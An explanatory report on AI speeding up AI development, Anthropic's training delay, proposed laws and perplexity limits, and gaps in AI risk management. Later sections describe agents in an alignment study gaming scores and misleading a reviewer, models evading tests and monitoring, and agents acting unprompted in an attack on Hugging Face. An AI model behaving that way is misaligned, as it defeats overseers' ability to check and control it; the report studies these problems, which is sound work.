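The doubling warrants caution because the index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

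Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

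METR's estimate is more credible because METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thinks the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

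Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the normal pace. Whether it has is a close call, because the central estimate for the index is just under two and METR's range extends well above and below that.

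OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that its early training stage improved steeply in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in computing power. He attributes a smaller part of the improvement to automation, although he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks a sudden run of major advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

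There is strong evidence that AI helps build AI, and moderately good evidence that it has nearly doubled the pace of this work at one company. The evidence about future progress is much weaker. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

### Whether safeguards fall behind, and how much it matters

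Faster progress in capabilities is a problem unless AI speeds up safety work just as much. AI does help with this work. Anthropic used its own models to find more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). A person can confirm a security flaw that a model finds, but it is much harder to confirm that a new model has safe goals, especially if it recognises tests. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in training.

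The July attack on Hugging Face is the main evidence that the gap between capabilities and safeguards is dangerous. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that it caused little tangible damage. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents could have built a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that controlled much of the internet. This is a forecast, and a sceptic can fairly reply that better monitoring would have stopped the attack without slowing development. Still, what the agents did unprompted in July makes the forecast reasonable to plan for.

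### What Anthropic did with the extra time

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Small-scale internal research continues during the delay. If the improvements are not good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

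Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires the most sensitive training to run on tightly restricted computers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

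This is useful evidence that a company can use a delay to do safety work. It does not show that the models became safer, because a count of repaired flaws doesn't measure how serious they were or how many remain. Anthropic denies that any security incident prompted the delay.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as moral restraint. In its stock market prospectus in October, Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month, which it said was to protect against the theft of weights. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay is a precaution or a missed deadline, but embedded evaluators could report which it was if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

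In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At a doubling time of four months, the task horizon grows by about 27% in six weeks. Losing that time is a real setback for a company in a close race, but a single delay does not slow later models.

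### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News and NTV set out its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
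3. Independent evaluators would work inside companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety standards. If they did not, officials could stop their training or deployment.

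The fourth principle is a waiting period, and the fifth is a conditional rule. Amodei rejects a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He also considers self-regulation insufficient, because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well.

The federal rules would be a minimum, and states could set stricter ones in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law.

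Amodei's proposal is much stronger than Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which included a narrow power to block models. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, likes many of the proposal's principles but thinks Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, according to Common Dreams (2026). He suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company whether it supports it.

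In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also agrees with much of the plan but worries about enforcement. A company that does not take risk assessments seriously could write one that meets the rules but reveals little. The law would need to specify who judges an assessment and what happens if it is poor.

### What a waiting period would do to the pace

Suppose a company takes G days to develop each new generation of models, and a law adds a wait of W days. If the company can get on with a share s of its normal work during the wait, its pace falls to

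G / (G + (1 − s) × W).

If generations are six months (about 182 days) apart, adding a 75-day wait to each slows development to 182/257, or about 71%, of its original pace when no other useful work overlaps with the wait. If half the wait overlaps with such work, the pace falls to about 83%.

| Wait | Pace if nothing overlaps | Pace if half the wait overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 96% |
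| 60 days | 75% | 86% |
| 75 days | 71% | 83% |
| 90 days | 67% | 80% |

Some overlap is very likely, because researchers could keep working with their previous model and their own ideas. The 71% figure is therefore close to the largest effect that a 75-day wait could have at this interval. The wait also would not undo the recent acceleration. If Anthropic now progresses 1.9 times as fast as it used to, 71% of that is still 1.35 times the old pace, and 83% is almost 1.6 times. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

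A fixed wait has more effect if AI makes development much faster. If a company needed only 30 days to develop each generation, a 75-day wait that did not overlap with development would cut its pace to 29% of what it would otherwise be. However quickly its models worked, it could not complete more than about five generations a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and this seems the best argument for it. The wait does little at today's speed but would limit a runaway process, provided the company could not do most of the work with its previous model.

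A law to slow development would have to close some loopholes. A company might release many small improvements, none of which counted as a major advance. It might also label research as safety work even though the results made models more capable.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei calls this a first small step and may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. That is 94% of the original speed, almost exactly what the formula gives for a 14-day wait.

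Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that extremely powerful AI would arrive six generations after full self-improvement begins. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total, while a 75-day wait would add about 15 months and give researchers considerably more time to study each model.

### OpenAI's shared limits and perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's proposal, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on how well models can be monitored, because OpenAI finds that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

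OpenAI wants to define these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity on the company's internal code. The perplexities in the table assume that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

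| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%, yet the models' abilities changed enormously. Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which value. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore mark the point past which models are unfamiliar, but it wouldn't indicate what those models could do.

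A perplexity threshold has an important advantage over the training-compute thresholds in existing laws, because a developer could not escape it by using a more efficient algorithm if the model predicted text just as well. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, so they could stop at an agreed value.

But perplexity does not capture anything that developers add after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity values barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The task horizon grew enormously over the same period. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations too.

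Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, while researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Infocom adds that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its results, because it measured its models on private code. A common, secret set of test texts held by an independent body would solve part of this problem.

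Pachocki admits most of these flaws and mentions another. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Near that limit, small improvements would correspond to large gains in intelligence, so equal steps on the scale would become steadily more dangerous.

The greater weakness is that OpenAI has named neither a first limit nor a date. Pachocki suggests that developers might have to invent new methods of monitoring a model's reasoning to replace today's, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he does not say how anyone would measure or verify success. The proposal also leaves the role of governments open. Until the companies settle these points, the proposal will not delay any model.

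### Proposed bans and California's cap

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive federal regulation. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

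A ban avoids one serious weakness of conditional rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a particular model will be, so conditional rules could let companies continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval". This objection is strong because tests are poor predictors of how models behave in real use.

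Someone would still have to decide which models the ban covers. GPT-6 Astra already answers nearly all of Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, though it is not better than people at everything. Read strictly, "surpasses human capabilities" could cover models that people use today, but if it were read loosely, a company could always avoid the ban by naming some task at which people were still better. A pause on advanced training would be easier to define, for example by computing power, but as algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models while staying below a compute threshold.

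California could act without Congress by passing the cap on recursive self-improvement that its November report suggested. Several of the leading developers are based in the state, so a cap there could affect much of the industry, though a company might move the research elsewhere. Congress could also block the cap by barring states from going further than federal law.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

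Companies that voluntarily hold back risk losing ground when they don't know what competitors are doing. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and gives its September halt as an example. Competition law makes coordination harder, because rivals who agree to limit their output may be forming an illegal cartel. Amodei wants governments to organise talks between companies and allow narrow exemptions from competition law for safety.

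Some people who work on AI support such proposals. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories thus accept that those tools do not yet exist.

A federal law could bind American companies whether or not they trusted each other, but it could not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies slowed to 71% of their pace while Chinese companies continued at the old American pace, a 12-month lead would last about 41 months and a six-month lead about 21. The lead would disappear sooner if Chinese companies sped up, and later if they depend heavily on copying American models.

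The rivalry is therefore a good argument against a long one-sided pause, but a weaker one against a modest waiting period. Amodei would also try to preserve the lead by other means, which The National lists as export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights and secrets. He backs three bills on chip controls. These measures might gain time, but they could also make China less willing to agree to a common slowdown.

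Anthropic had proposed a wider agreement in June. Scientific American reports that it suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. Inspectors can count missiles and find large data centres, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic understated how hard control would be.

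The dialogue between the United States and China is the most important practical test so far. Its incident channel could help keep an accident from becoming a diplomatic crisis, but the channel is far from an agreement to slow development. When Amodei praised the dialogue on 30 November, he mentioned only the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. A shared definition of a serious incident would be a sensible next step, because both governments could try it without giving up any capability.

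The United Nations has made less progress. More than 20 countries suggested an international institution in a declaration. It could set standards and collect evidence, but it could not slow frontier AI development while the United States rejects global control of AI. It is therefore plausible that rival American companies would go along with a slowdown under a federal law, but so far unproven that rival countries would.

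### The costs of delay, and the politics

Slower progress would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A treatment that was five years away and depended entirely on better frontier models would take about seven years at 71% of the pace. The true delay would probably be shorter, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and drug development also depends on clinical trials. Supporters of a slowdown still need to address the harm to patients who cannot wait.

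A slowdown might also protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only firms with large legal teams could cope with Amodei's rules, and that the plan does nothing to restrain the regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has warned of a cartel. The risk of protecting the leaders is greatest when they write the shared standards themselves. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly restrict the leaders and might help others catch up, which gives companies behind them their own reason to support it.

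The Trump administration has opposed slowing down. Trump dismissed Amodei's September appeal by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and his adviser David Sacks argued that Amodei should not run Anthropic if he truly believes that frontier AI could end humanity. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a law has better prospects in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it. Congress could override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so supporters would also need many Republicans.

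## Which research gaps remain and how fast they can close

Slowing development helps only if people use the time to solve the problems that limit safeguards. Some of these problems need new science, but others need only money, access or a legal duty, and a company could have dealt with them already.

### Three kinds of open problem

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. For each stage, they compared established standards with what AI developers do, listed the questions that remain open and named the people best placed to answer them. They sorted the resulting 39 problems into three types:

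- **Lack of consensus.** Researchers do not yet agree on an answer. One example is how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it stays removed.
- **Conflict with established risk management.** A standard method exists but does not fit frontier AI. For example, engineers normally add up a product's separate risks, but nobody knows how to add financial losses from hacking to lost privacy.
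- **Shortcomings in implementation.** People broadly agree on what to do, but developers do it unevenly or not at all. When they document a model, for instance, they fill in the sections on its limitations and evaluation less often than most others.

About half of the problems listed by Ziosi and colleagues are conflicts with established methods, about a third are shortcomings in implementation, and about a fifth reflect a lack of scientific consensus. They warn that their list is illustrative and that a poorly understood area may produce few clear questions, so science is not necessarily the smallest obstacle.

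Experiments can settle disagreements among experts. When a standard method does not fit general-purpose AI, engineers and standards bodies have to adapt it, and sometimes a government has to make a choice that used to follow from the method. When companies skip a known practice, more research will not help, but a budget, a deadline or a law might. Confusing these three types of gap wastes time, because a company can present the lack of an auditor as a research question, and a legislature can demand a test that nobody knows how to design.

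### From test scores to expected harm

Researchers do not agree on how to turn a test result into a probability of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It calculates the expected annual loss from each by multiplying the four quantities from the invented ransomware example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

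The researchers first estimated these values without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then estimated how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each value, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers.

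Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one kind of attack. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A simulation then drew values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

Small errors matter because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it succeeds 7.8% of the time (0.6^5). At 70% per step, it succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often.

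The best AI available in late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine models. AI seemed to reduce losses in the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. That reduction is at least partly an artefact, because the language model's estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline and left out some of the very large losses that raise an average.

For the one attack that the human experts and the language model both assessed, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the experts'. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The results for the other eight attacks are therefore weak evidence, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for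 decisions. The exercise is still useful because it shows where experts disagree, which a label such as "high risk" would not show.

Even the amount of harm that occurs without AI is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If AI increased cybercrime by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year using the global estimate but $166 million using the FBI's figure.

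Anterola and colleagues also multiply the expected harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. They chose these values as illustrations. They found too little evidence to propose any numerical limit for biological weapons.

Some of the missing evidence exists but is private. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Compulsory incident reports and access to developers' usage records would probably help at least as much as better statistics. Until then, assessors have to use judgement where evidence is missing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) finds that risk assessments still rely mainly on model tests, incident monitoring and the opinions of experts and institutions.

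### A risk tolerance without an accident record

Ziosi and colleagues classify the way AI developers choose a risk tolerance as conflicting with established risk management. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers have no comparable figures.

Nuclear engineers estimate such numbers without waiting for accidents to confirm them. They trace a feared event back to the failures that could cause it, and follow each failure forward to its consequences. This works best when the parts have known failure rates, as pumps and valves do, but a language model has no comparable parts.

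The missing accident record therefore makes it hard to prove that a model meets a limit, but a society can still set one. That choice is political, as the British MPs argued, and a parliament could make it before the science is ready. Developers would then have to show that their models meet the limit or admit that they cannot show it.

Expert opinion alone is not enough to set the limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave substantial probability to both catastrophic and mid-scale harm if governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks. They seem less sure how large the harm would be than whether it would occur.

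A guaranteed loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected number of deaths, but few governments would treat them alike. This is a reason to set separate limits for different levels of severity.

Another approach comes from European transport regulation, which requires a new system to add no more risk than the best existing ones. For AI, regulators would have to fix the baseline at a particular year so that small increases in risk don't build up unnoticed.

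Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so Anterola and colleagues propose a limit based on the speed of AI progress. A model would cross the limit if it broke clearly from the earlier trend. This makes the limit easier to check, but someone still has to decide how much acceleration to allow.

### Audits that companies could start now

An internal auditor is an employee who checks whether a company follows its own rules and who reports to the board instead of to the managers under review. SaferAI gave seven of 12 published frameworks 0% on internal audit. Ziosi and colleagues leave company governance out of their review, but the lack of internal auditors fits their implementation type, which includes two closely related problems, the lack of independent outside assessment and weak rules on when staff may start using a new model.

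An auditor could sample security alerts and check who saw them, how quickly staff responded and whether anyone had the authority to stop the work. None of this needs new science. At $500,000 per person, a team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

The company pays internal auditors, as it does outside ones, and neither can enforce a vague policy. But a law requiring companies to appoint internal auditors would cost little and could take effect long before researchers agree on how to calculate risk.

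### Which gaps matter most

The table ranks the main gaps by how much else depends on closing them.

| Rank | Gap | What depends on it | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests that predict behaviour in real use | Capability thresholds, safety cases, conditional limits on development | New science and access to usage records |
| 2 | Monitoring that works when models write down less of their reasoning | Safe internal use, timely use of off switches | New science |
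| 3 | An agreed risk tolerance | Safety margins, audits, decisions to release or stop a model | A political decision, then a legal duty |
| 4 | Estimates of harm from test results | Proof that a model meets the tolerance | New science and incident data |
| 5 | Independent audits inside and outside companies | Trust in what companies report | Money, access and obligation |
| 6 | Safeguards that survive retraining | Safe release of dangerous open-weight models | New science |

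Any ranking of these gaps is a matter of judgement. Tests come first because almost every other measure starts from a test result. Safeguards that survive retraining come last because developers can keep dangerous weights private in the meantime. Anyone who expects dangerous models to be published anyway would rank these safeguards higher.

It is sometimes better to start with a less important gap. Audits rank fifth in importance, but companies could introduce them within months, and outside auditors could give researchers some of the access they need to improve the tests.

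### Alignment research by AI agents

If AI speeds up capability research, it might also speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in August. They had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct bad behaviour in small open-weight models.

The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time: agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deceiving, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

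Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results.

The program scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% counted as half. It combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unchanged scored zero, even if it improved the others. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

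For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

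The comparison favoured the agents. They could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero under the rules, so any positive score from the agents would have beaten them.

The agents' cost advantage is more convincing. A single untested idea from a researcher cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour per agent and not counting the chips, and produced many tested methods.

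In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a promising sign that a model can help align a stronger successor, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

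### Whether people can check the work

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating. The monitor that approved the code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it could have shared their blind spots.

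*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such blind spots are dangerous even if no agent means to sabotage the research. Much alignment research consists of judgements without a clear right answer, such as whether good behaviour in a test shows that a model is safe. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss.

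Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1% (0.5^10). But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every study fails when it is false, the chance rises to about 10%. A safety case that treated the studies as independent would understate the risk about a hundredfold.

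The volume of work is also a problem, because one person spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would need 40 working weeks to check them all. Using more agents as reviewers would save time but could add more shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest breaking hard judgements into smaller questions that people can answer, but existing ways of doing this do not handle related errors well. They also propose testing agents on problems that only an expert can check, to learn which kinds of review catch mistakes.

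The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks, and they acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or rare. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only in long tasks. In 30 days, one agent could run 1,440 half-hour experiments but only ten three-day ones. The slow experiments may well be the important ones, because OpenAI's most worrying models misbehaved during long assignments.

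Agents can therefore speed up safety research, but unevenly. They already seem useful for reducing known failures that a benchmark measures well. They are much less proven on the two top-ranked gaps, because an agent can raise a test score without showing that the test predicts real behaviour.

### People and money

An estimated 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. That was up from about 400 in 2022, including 300 technical researchers. These estimates are partly guesswork and may miss many safety staff at large companies.

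The technical workforce doubled in three years. In that much time, the task horizon grows about 35-fold (2^(36/7)), even if it doubles only every seven months. Headcount and task length measure different things, but hiring alone is unlikely to keep up.

Companies can reassign staff to safety work faster than the field can train new researchers. In late 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety and related work. That is about a sixth of the number of technical safety researchers counted in 2025, although some of the reassigned staff will work on security.

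Total safety spending is hard to establish because companies rarely publish separate budgets for it. METR's $71 million in 2026 commitments shows that a leading evaluator can raise substantial sums. Funders can also buy more computing power for automated research, but they cannot quickly add experienced people to check the results. Recruits who started training in December 2026 would need until mid-2029 to gain 2.5 years of experience, the average for the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study. Audit and incident reporting could grow sooner, because companies can hire people who already do similar work in banking, aviation and computer security.
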